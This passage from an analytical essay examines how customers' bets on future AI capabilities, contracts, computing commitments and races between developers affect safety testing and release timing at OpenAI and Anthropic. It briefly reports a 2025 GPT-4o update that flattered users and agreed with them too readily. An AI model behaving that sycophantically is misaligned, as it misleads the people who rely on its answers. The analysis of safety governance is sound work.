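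In the worked example, a committed firm with a high switching cost has good reason to complain, because it would pay up to $2.0m to avoid the three-month delay, compared with $1.25m for an uncommitted firm. But if the developer knows the firm cannot leave, it can ignore the complaint without losing much in the short term. The firms that a delay hurts most may therefore have the least influence over it, unless they spend enough for the developer to care about their goodwill.

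A developer still faces some pressure to release when switching costs are high. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) point out in *Coordination and Lock-In* that when changing supplier is expensive, a customer's first purchase commits it to a series of later ones. Contracts often cover only the present, so sellers compete hard for new customers, often with low introductory prices, and expect to earn the money back once those customers are locked in. Firms choosing their first supplier have no switching cost, so they can sign up with whichever developer is ready. A developer whose model is late when many firms are making that choice may lose them for years.

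High switching costs make a developer's existing customers less likely to leave and each new one more valuable. Farrell and Klemperer explain that if a seller must charge everyone the same price, the more locked-in customers it has, the more weight it puts on profiting from them relative to winning new ones. A small developer would then feel more pressure to be first than a large one. But the AI market is growing so fast that new customers matter a great deal even to the largest developers.

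### How easily firms change supplier in practice

The quickest customers switch to newer models within months. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can change models by editing one line of code. After its first few weeks on sale, a leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The market grew so much that a typical model still earned roughly the same dollar revenue a year later, but a developer that released no newer model would have missed nearly all of the growth.

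Even these buyers take time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment to a new model takes about five and a half weeks, because buyers have to test it on their own work and adapt their software. The speed depends on the task. A leading model's share of use halved in nine weeks for programming and about seven months for role-play, but did not fall for translation.

The study also suggests that customers can usually find an alternative. It tracked the flagship models of four developers, and each faced a comparable or better rival release more than once every two weeks. But rivals that only match today's best model don't help a firm that has bet on a future capability. If the delayed model would have been the first to handle the firm's harder cases, the firm has no alternative until another developer releases a model that can.

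OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch models. Zhang and colleagues note that large enterprises with negotiated contracts are absent from the data, and expect them to switch more slowly. Bets on future capabilities also seem most concentrated among these enterprises, so surveys of them are more relevant than the OpenRouter data, though less precise.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed executives at 100 large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). In January 2026, 81% of the companies were using or testing models from at least three families; less than a year earlier, the figure was 68%. Many had shifted from retraining models on their own data to writing better instructions and sending different tasks to different models, which should make switching easier. But the firm concluded that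 switching costs were rising. Many OpenAI customers were still running older models because these worked well enough. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so it stands to gain if people believe that early customers stay.

Other sources also report that using several suppliers is normal. Okta, which sells login software, found in records from more than 20,000 organisations that most of its enterprise customers were using more than one AI platform in June 2026. That count includes Microsoft's office software and tools for transcribing meetings, so a company counted as using two platforms may not have two models that do the same job. In a poll of 600 chief information officers commissioned by Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses, 81% expected to rely on at least two model suppliers in 2026. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) had already found that using several models at once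 was common among the smaller software businesses on OpenRouter.

A firm with three suppliers may still be unable to replace one with another. In the Dataiku poll, 93% said that different models were better for different uses. A bank that uses one developer's model for programming and another's for customer service may depend completely on each developer for that task. But the bank already has a contract and a security review in place with the second developer, which removes some of the cost of switching.

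Software businesses that buy through a marketplace therefore probably belong in the top row of the table. They leave quickly whether or not they have made a bet, and a developer that fears losing them would hurry to release even if no firm had ever cut staff in anticipation of AI. Large companies are probably spread across all three rows, and surveys like these cannot show how many are in the middle row, where bets affect how quickly customers leave.

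### What the developer weighs against more testing

Suppose the developer has 100 committed customers, each worth $5m in future profit, so $500m is at stake. These would be unusually large customers. Companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey spent an average of about $7m a year on language models but divided it among several suppliers, and the median large firm in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey expected to spend only $300,000 on all its AI.

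The developer is considering another three months of testing, which would cut the chance of a serious incident by two percentage points. Suppose an incident would do $100bn of harm, of which the developer would bear $10bn through lawsuits, lost sales and a lower share price. Then the testing is worth $200m to the developer (2% of $10bn) and $2bn to society as a whole.

If all 100 customers left during the delay, the developer would lose $500m to save $200m, so a developer that cared only about profit would skip the testing. But the delay would cost the customers at most $200m in total, and most of the developer's lost $500m would go to a rival. Skipping the testing would therefore give up $2bn of safety to spare society a much smaller loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of mismatch a market failure and notes that many of the harms from AI fall on people who neither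 make nor buy it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every customer leaves. The testing is worthwhile as long as the developer loses fewer than 40 of them, or less than $200m. If their switching costs are instead spread evenly between zero and $4m, a three-month delay would cause 50 of the committed customers to leave, costing the developer $250m. If none of them had made a bet, about 31 would leave, costing about $155m. In this case the bets change the decision, because they raise the developer's loss above $200m.

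Customers' bets change the developer's decision about testing only within a fairly narrow range of switching costs. If those costs ran from zero to $2m, the developer would lose more than $300m even without any bets, so it would skip the testing with or without them. If they ran from zero to $6m, it would lose about $167m even with every customer committed, so it would do the testing.

The developer's share of the harm matters just as much. If the developer bore $25bn of the $100bn harm instead of $10bn, the testing would be worth $500m to it, enough to outweigh losing every customer. Stricter liability could therefore have the same effect as more patient customers. Customers who cannot leave might instead offer to pay for an earlier release. These 100 committed firms would together pay up to $200m to avoid the delay, which equals the value of the testing to a developer that bears $10bn of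 the harm. Without the bets, they would pay no more than $125m.

The two-percentage-point reduction in risk is the least certain number in the example. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened, so people inside the company have to estimate it, knowing what the delay will cost. If they decide that testing would cut the risk by only half a point, the testing is worth $50m to the developer, and losing eleven customers would cost more than that. Pressure from customers could therefore weaken a release gate by making the estimators slightly more optimistic, without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

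Finally, the $2bn figure is based on the assumption that customers who leave don't switch to an equally dangerous model. If they move to a rival whose model is as capable and no better tested, the first developer's caution protects fewer people than it seems to. Developers often use this argument against slowing down when their rivals don't, and it has some merit. But it holds only if the rival's model is in fact as capable and as poorly tested, and the developer making the argument is not a neutral judge of that.

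### Races between developers

So far we have assumed that the rival already has a finished model, but in practice the rival is making the same choice as the developer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A safe success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to the others, so e measures how much a team minds losing the race. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

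If the teams do not know how capable they are, each has the same 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams. A team that cuts its safety level, s, a little raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is more than 1.

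With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster rises to one in three at e = 0.75 and one in two at e = 1. With five teams and e = 1, it is four in five.

This model doesn't include customers, but they would fairly clearly affect it through e. If firms that have bet on future capabilities go to whichever developer is ready first and then stay there, a developer loses more by coming second, and e rises. In the model, this could matter a lot when e is already high, but not at all when e is low enough for every team to choose complete safety. The model also exaggerates the effect of any one customer, because it gives the whole market to the winner of a single race. Real developers release several AI models a year and can win customers back.

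*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, racing at full speed is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing its own plan. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, either can happen. So the two firms, which care only about profit, will sometimes hold back without a government telling them to.

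Their formulas show how customers could affect whether firms race. In an invented example, two evenly matched firms racing side by side at full speed would each increase their profits by 10% a year, safety research moves at half that speed, and the risk of disaster is constant once the firms are ahead of that research. The firms then do better by pacing themselves together only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. If customers with capability bets paid enough for a better model to raise profit growth to 20% a year, the firms would do better to race at any risk below 10% a year. Customers' eagerness could therefore make developers accept more danger even if no customer threatened to leave.

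Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it mostly uses information to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up, and secrecy gives a firm that cheats time to build a lead. Frontier developers face each other repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation.

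A developer's position in the race may also matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. People who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, while people who fell behind kept choosing it. They were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. If companies behave at all like this, losing customers would put more strain on the safety checks of a developer that is already behind than on those of the leader. But the participants had no safety staff, regulators or reputation to think about.

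Customers do not always push for speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells to several competing firms. When the AI makes a mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice, the firm using it pays for the damage. The firms therefore want safer AI, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of its safety work. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and it leaves out timing, so it does not account for what a delayed release would cost the firms.

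Customers also have to keep checking what they buy. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models how users and AI companies adapt to each other over time, found that if users trust the companies completely, the companies can shift more and more risk onto them. A firm that has dismissed half of its support staff has fewer people to notice the AI's errors. It loses money every month the next model is late, and it will also pay for some of that model's mistakes. It would want the developer to hurry, but also to test thoroughly for the errors the firm would have to deal with. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

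## How customers' needs reach the developer

A customer that loses money every month a model is late can affect the release only if someone at the developer has a reason to care. The developer may have publicly promised a better model. It may also earn less from the customer until it releases that model, or have ordered computing capacity that it can pay for only with new revenue.

### Promises about models to come

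Developers have encouraged startup founders to plan for models that do not exist yet. In June 2025, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told founders at Y Combinator's AI Startup School that it was a good idea to build products that didn't quite work. He said that if Claude 4 was not smart enough for a product, they could expect a Claude 5 that would be. In podcast interviews in February 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told founders to build for the model that would exist in six months and warned that their product would not work very well until then.

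Sam Altman had been saying much the same since 2024, when he warned that OpenAI would steamroll start-ups whose products only patched the weaknesses of current models. In June 2025, at a conference run by the data company Snowflake, he told large companies that within a year models would be able to solve important business problems that teams of people could not. In January 2026 he suggested that founders ask themselves whether they would be happy or sad if GPT-6 were amazing.

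For a software start-up this is often good advice. If its product starts working six months late, it has lost half a year of salaries, and a rival that waited may have nothing to sell. A company that applies the same reasoning to its support department takes a much bigger risk, because it has to keep serving customers in the meantime. Kaplan and Cherny were talking to people who build products, not telling companies to dismiss staff, but an executive deciding how many people to keep can easily draw that conclusion from the same forecasts.

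Promises like these can also bind the people who make them. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of technology, described this process in 1998. Someone promises that a technology will be able to do something, usually to attract attention or money. If others believe the promise, they give the promiser money and freedom to work on it, and start making their own plans. Those plans specify what the technology has to do and roughly when, so the promised capability becomes a requirement. By then even people who doubt the promise may have to act on it, because they expect everyone else to.

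Moore's law is a standard example of a prediction that helped to make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. He later changed the period to two years. The chip industry turned his prediction into published roadmaps with target dates, and the makers of factory equipment and software planned around them. Chip makers expected to lose business to competitors that kept to the schedule if they fell behind it themselves.

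A firm that cuts staff because it believes forecasts of AI capabilities will hold the developer to those forecasts if it can. Inside the developer, managers treat the forecast as a target and assign people and computers to meeting it. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and one that could do research by itself by March 2028.

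Most promises about AI are much vaguer than chip roadmaps, which specified sizes and years, so anyone could see when a company missed a target. A developer that has promised "Claude 5" can keep its promise by giving that name to whatever model it has ready. Anthropic did release a Claude Opus 5, but users disliked it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A founder who had built a product for Claude 5 on Kaplan's advice may still have been waiting for a model that could run it. Vague promises are easier to make and to get out of, and they probably put less pressure on release dates than Moore's law put on chip makers.

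Inside the developer, the pressure to keep a promise falls mainly on the executives who made it and on the product teams. Public statements show that developers encourage customers to bet on future capabilities, but not that any developer relaxed its release requirements to keep a promise. Evidence of that would have to come from inside the company, such as a message in which a manager cited a public promise as a reason to stop testing.

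### Contracts and large accounts

Contracts give customers a more direct way to affect the developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its initial public offering, led to the most detailed public look so far at its business. The company's revenue was $386m in 2024, $4.6bn in 2025 and $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

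About 80% of the revenue in that half-year came from business customers who pay by usage. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of this revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and that contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A firm waiting for a better model therefore puts pressure on the developer without making threats, because the developer is already going without some of its fees. A salesperson notices that the account has stopped growing, asks why, and is told that the model can't yet handle the harder cases.

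Sales staff at Anthropic have good reason to worry about an account that stops growing. The company's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This means that existing customers, as a group, were paying about nine times what they had paid a year earlier. Much of the company's growth comes from customers who find more work for its models, and a better model lets them hand over more.

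More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). The company would not necessarily lose 80% of its revenue if it released nothing for six months, because many customers who moved to a newer Claude model would otherwise have kept using the old one. Still, the figure is consistent with the quick turnover of leading models on OpenRouter.

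A few of Anthropic's customers are large enough for senior executives to notice each one. In the twelve months to the end of September, about 250 customers brought in more than $10m each, more than 1,900 brought in over $1m, and more than 11,900 brought in over $100,000, according to Rijo. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3bn, or an average of $1.7bn each. If one of the five left, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue, as much as it would lose if well over a hundred $10m customers left.

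A developer's biggest customers may be companies that sell AI to other businesses, rather than firms that have cut staff in anticipation of AI. In 2025, press reports named two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, as Anthropic's largest customers. Companies like these want the next model because their rivals will have it. A bank that has dismissed half its call-centre staff may urgently need the same model but spend a hundredth as much.

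Ordinary large companies still spend very little on Claude. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Claude made up less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter, according to Fried. A dollar of AI fees can replace several dollars of wages, so these companies may depend on Claude more than their spending shows. But even if each dollar of fees replaced ten dollars of wages, Claude would be replacing less than 1% of their expenses. This fits the surveys in which most large firms had made only small cuts.

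### What the contracts promise

Anthropic has been trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts that cannot be cancelled and set a minimum spend, in exchange for lower prices. In June 2026 it had about $10.8bn of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn, slightly less than it earned in the three months to June. Meanwhile, its own suppliers were signing it to multi-year contracts.

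A minimum spend shifts a customer's influence toward signing and renewal. In the middle of a three-year contract, the customer has to pay even if the next model is late, so the developer can postpone a release without losing that money. At signing or renewal, the customer can compare the models that several developers have planned, which gives a salesperson seeking a three-year commitment a strong incentive to promote next year's model. If Anthropic succeeds in moving customers to long contracts, pressure from those customers should be weaker most of the time and stronger around a few large renewals.

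The reported contract terms cover prices, minimum spending and notice, and none commits Anthropic to a capability or a release date. Contracts with large customers are usually confidential, so a few may contain such a promise, but it would be an odd risk for a developer to take. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, and a missed date would give the customer a legal claim. Developers probably make their promises about future models in speeches and sales meetings, where customers cannot enforce them.

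Customers that can leave on short notice may still find it hard to do so. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that they would not drop it just because they were offered another model. It predicts that a lead on benchmarks will fade far sooner than the difficulty of switching. PitchBook sells research to investors in companies like Anthropic, but the argument is reasonable for programming. It is weaker for customers who buy through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. These services also sell other developers' models, so a customer can often try one without signing up a new supplier.

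Developers also hear from customers directly, through engineers whom OpenAI and Anthropic both place with large customers to help them build AI into their work. Part of these engineers' job is to report which tasks the model fails at. They probably know better than anyone else at the developer what a customer has staked on the next model, since they may have helped redesign the department that needs it. Their reports can also give the developer a reason to hold a model back, because the engineers see errors that laboratory tests miss.

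Some customers get a new model before its general release and report on how well it does their work. Developers often quote the favourable reports at launch. Early access can relieve pressure, because the customers who need the model most can start using it while testing continues. But once a customer has moved real work to an early version, withdrawing it would disrupt that work. A tester who finds a serious problem in the week before release then has to persuade colleagues to disappoint customers they know and who already like the model.

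### Computing capacity ordered in advance

Developers have to order computing capacity years before they know how many customers will pay for it. Anthropic's filing of 2 November, an update of its S-1, put its commitments at about $895.4bn, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Readers of the original filing a week earlier had counted anywhere from $637bn to about $800bn. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the dates by which the money falls due, from which one can work out the average for each year:

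| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $70bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $378bn | $116bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448bn | $30bn |

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17.0bn, an annual rate of $68bn. If revenue stopped growing, it would fall slightly short of the company's computing bill for the next twelve months and far short in the three years after that. Kahn quotes the company telling investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, adds that missing some of the payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements.

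Anthropic's position is less alarming than it looks from those totals. About $213.8bn of the commitments are conditional or can be terminated. Its deal with SpaceX could cost it up to $120.5bn by 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Revenue also rose 47% in the third quarter. At that rate it would pass $116bn a year within two more quarters, although Anthropic expects growth to slow and warns that revenue may not grow at all.

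Developers take customers' plans into account when they forecast demand. If many firms say they will hand over half their support work to AI next year, a developer can justify ordering more computing capacity, and lenders and suppliers will be more willing to agree. Once the developer has signed the contracts, it owes the money whether or not those firms follow through. It then needs a model good enough to make them spend as much as it forecast, so it is also betting on future capabilities.

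The finance chief, the board and, since November, outside shareholders feel this pressure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a hypothetical launch that the safety team wants to postpone for more testing. The company has already promised customers delivery and reserved the computing capacity, so the sales team wants to go ahead and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results. Sharma, who advises on AI standards, proposes that before approving a launch, boards have the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay.

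A rough estimate for Anthropic is reassuring. Its computing commitments for the coming year average about $17bn every 90 days. At the end of June it had more than $130bn in cash and short-term investments, enough to make those payments for over a year and a half without any revenue. During a delay it would still sell its existing models, which brought in about as much in the third quarter as it will owe for computing in an average 90 days. It has also raised new money through its initial public offering, which closed on 20 November. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5bn worth, though existing shareholders may have sold some of them.

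Anthropic would not have to release a model early to pay its bills in 2027. But a delay could slow its growth, which would make it more expensive to raise money for the much larger payments due from late 2027 onwards. This pressure is weaker than that of a cash shortage, but it starts sooner, because investors react to a disappointing quarter long before a company runs out of money.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and delay

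Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue. It also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to better protect its models from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A prospectus lists almost everything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning alone proves little. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic will accept slower progress for security, although it came at the start of training, when no customer was relying on a launch date.

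The filing also describes a group called the Frontier Red Team, which studies whether a new model could help people carry out cyberattacks before it is released. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to release the model, and may delay it, restrict access or keep it from general use, according to Sharma. A committee of the board helps oversee safety. Deciding case by case lets the company respond to an unexpected danger, but also leaves more room for argument when a large customer is waiting. Sharma says investors should ask how management, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would settle a disagreement, and whether the arrangements would survive the financial pressure of a delay.

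Outside shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most companies. The law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its public purpose, which Anthropic describes as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust can elect a majority of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An investor angry about a delayed model could sell shares but not replace the people who delayed it. The same arrangement makes it hard for outside shareholders to object if the company hurries. Only investors who have held at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year can sue to enforce the trust's terms.

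A falling share price would still matter to executives, since Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and will need to raise more money. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. It also warned that a safety failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. An investor who followed this advice would want Anthropic to be both quick and careful, but would notice a missed launch far more easily than a skipped test. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that neither commercial nor political pressure would decide how fast it develops AI, according to EconoTimes.

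That statement may soon be tested. According to Rijo, the November update says that Anthropic "may imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which would bring in extra safety rules. If so, the company would have to do more safety work shortly before its computing payments rise steeply.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not gone public, so much less is known about its finances. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175bn a year. He expected annualized revenue to be above $20bn by the end of that year, so the average yearly commitment would have been almost nine times revenue. Anthropic's average yearly commitment in its heaviest period, $116bn, is less than twice its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The comparison makes Anthropic's position look stronger than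 it is, because its revenue figure is from almost a year later in a very fast-growing market, and Altman's total probably included plans less definite than signed contracts. In February 2026 OpenAI was giving investors a lower figure of around $600bn for computing up to 2030, according to CNBC.

By these numbers, OpenAI needed rapid growth more at the end of 2025 than Anthropic does now. If computing commitments were the main reason developers hurried, we would expect OpenAI to have cut more corners in that period. But the companies also differ in their leaders, safety rules and mix of customers, any of which could explain a difference in their releases.

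### When the developer has no capacity to spare

A developer gains little from more demand if it lacks the computing capacity to serve it. Anthropic says it has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply, according to Franzen. In the third quarter it used $5.0bn of capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. This spending, along with $2.0bn of charges for a donation scheme, turned an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter into a loss of $567m. Altman also said in November 2025 that a severe shortage of computing power was forcing OpenAI to limit the use of its products and hold back new features and models.

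Suppose a developer's long-term contracts give it enough capacity to serve 100 units of work, and it sells them all at $1 each. A new model would bring in customers for another 30 units, but the developer would have to rent capacity for them at short notice for $0.90 a unit. It would earn an extra $30 and keep only $3, so it would gain little by hurrying the release. A customer that complained about the delay would be asking the developer to take on work for little profit.

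The following year, new data centres open and the developer has paid for 150 units, while its customers still want only 100. The new model would again bring in 30 units of work, but idle capacity can now handle it, so the developer keeps the whole $30, ten times what the same release was worth before. A shortage of computing therefore postpones the pressure to release, which builds when the capacity arrives and the fixed payments begin. For Anthropic, that suggests the period from late 2027 to 2030.

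Even during a shortage, a developer can gain from a new model by charging more. If the model makes each unit of work worth $1.50 to customers, the developer can charge that price and earn $150 from the same 100 units. The developer can also replace an old model with a new one without adding computers. So the shortage weakens customers' influence most when they want more of the same work done, and least when they would pay extra for work that no existing model can do. Firms that have bet on future capabilities would pay extra for such work, which makes them attractive customers even to a developer that has sold all its capacity.

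### Financial pressure without capability bets

Computing commitments would push developers to release quickly even if no customer had cut staff in advance. A developer has to pay for its data centres whether its customers are firms in trouble or programmers who like the latest tools. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which counted as a disappointment. Mowshowitz, who comments on AI, attributes the slowdown largely to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, along with customers' concerns about data retention and perhaps the season. This suggests that revenue depends partly on ordinary competition, since some customers chose a better model. Mowshowitz also interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself.

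A rough estimate suggests that customers' bets on future capabilities account for only a small part of developers' current revenue. The earlier guess was that American firms were counting on future models to replace about 125,000 jobs in 2026. If firms paid $20,000 a year in AI fees for each of those jobs, they would spend $2.5bn, shared among all developers. That is less than 4% of Anthropic's revenue alone at its third-quarter rate. The guess is a net figure for one country and one year, but even if the true figure were five times as high, most of the money for data centres would have to come from elsewhere.

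The bets may have more influence on what developers expect to earn later. Committing to $116bn a year of computing makes sense only if businesses are going to hand over much more of their work than they do in 2026. When a company like Block dismisses 40% of its staff and credits AI, a developer can show that to investors as a sign of what is coming. If those firms then rehire, as many have, the developer is left with capacity that it ordered partly because of their plans. It would need a better model sooner, even though the customers who had encouraged the spending would no longer be waiting for one.

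## Releases that were hurried, limited or delayed, 2024 to 2026

If customers' plans affect safety, the effect must eventually appear in how developers release their models. Between 2024 and 2026, developers hurried some releases, limited others to selected customers and postponed a few. Outsiders can usually tell roughly what happened, but the reasons are harder to establish because most of the people who know them work for the developers.

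### Hurried launches at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. One insider told the newspaper that OpenAI had basically failed at the process. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published its full safety report in August.

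OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference opened, which suggests it was hurrying to get ahead of a rival. Customers' bets on future capabilities can hardly explain the haste, because few firms had by then cut staff in anticipation of better models. OpenAI was also willing to keep paying users waiting. In June it postponed by a month the first release to subscribers of a new voice mode it had demonstrated at the launch, partly to get better at detecting and refusing certain content.

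OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. In February 2025 it dropped its plan to release o3 separately, then revived the plan in early April because GPT-5 was running late. The Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) on 11 April. In it, according to TechBriefly (2025), eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they now had "just days" for evaluations. Testers had six months for GPT-4. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April.

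The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because o3's testers could reuse methods and results from earlier models. But GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, and a test lasting a few days would miss such a danger unless the methods had become much faster. OpenAI told the Financial Times that they had, thanks to automated tests. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR wrote that it had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than with the earlier o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Early access lets testers start sooner, but the version they test may differ from the one customers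 get.

One person testing o3 gave a reason that supports the claim about customers. The tester said that tests had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, but "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", as quoted in Windows Central. Few people have publicly blamed demand for a hurried release so directly. But this was a single anonymous tester, who may not have known why managers chose the date. The tester also did not mention any customer that had bet on future capabilities, and "demand" could mean the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, or programmers who like to have the newest model.

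Other sources blamed competition. OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong new model, about three weeks before o3 came out. OpenAI's change of plan may have mattered as much. If it decided in early April to release o3 in mid-April, testers who started after then had two weeks at most.

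On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. It withdrew the update within days. The company later acknowledged that it had gone ahead because people who tried the new version liked it, even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The testers could not yet support their concern with numbers. The users who liked the update wanted a pleasant assistant at the time and were not waiting for a future capability.

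### Two rewritten frameworks

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. A document like that takes months to write, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI changed it to suit the release. OpenAI said that its models were improving more often and that it had built more automated tests to keep up. It also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, and now deals with it through its rules for users.

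The most controversial addition says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI did not cite customers' deadlines as a reason for any of these changes, although customers may be part of the reason it releases models more often.

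Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy followed on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also gave three other reasons for the change, none of them about customers: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements by itself.

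In the same month, however, one customer, the Pentagon, was demanding to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This dispute is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because it was about how a customer may use a model after release, and because Anthropic refused the demand.

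In October, Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Before the rewrite, Anthropic had promised to stop in roughly that situation, so the promise would have been more relevant by then.

Both companies admitted that rivals influenced their rules, which is also unflattering, so their silence about customers is slightly more informative.

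### Models that only some customers could use

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected partners instead of releasing it to everyone, according to The Information. Anthropic chose this staged release, in which a few users get the model before others, before the government had begun to intervene in releases. A developer that gave in easily to impatient customers would have sold such a model widely. But Anthropic has at times been short of computing capacity and might not have been able to serve everyone who wanted Mythos, so it may have lost fewer sales by limiting the release than it seems.

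Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June with safeguards against misuse, while trusted organisations continued to use a version of Mythos without them. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using either model because of the models' hacking abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it shut off both models for all users. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

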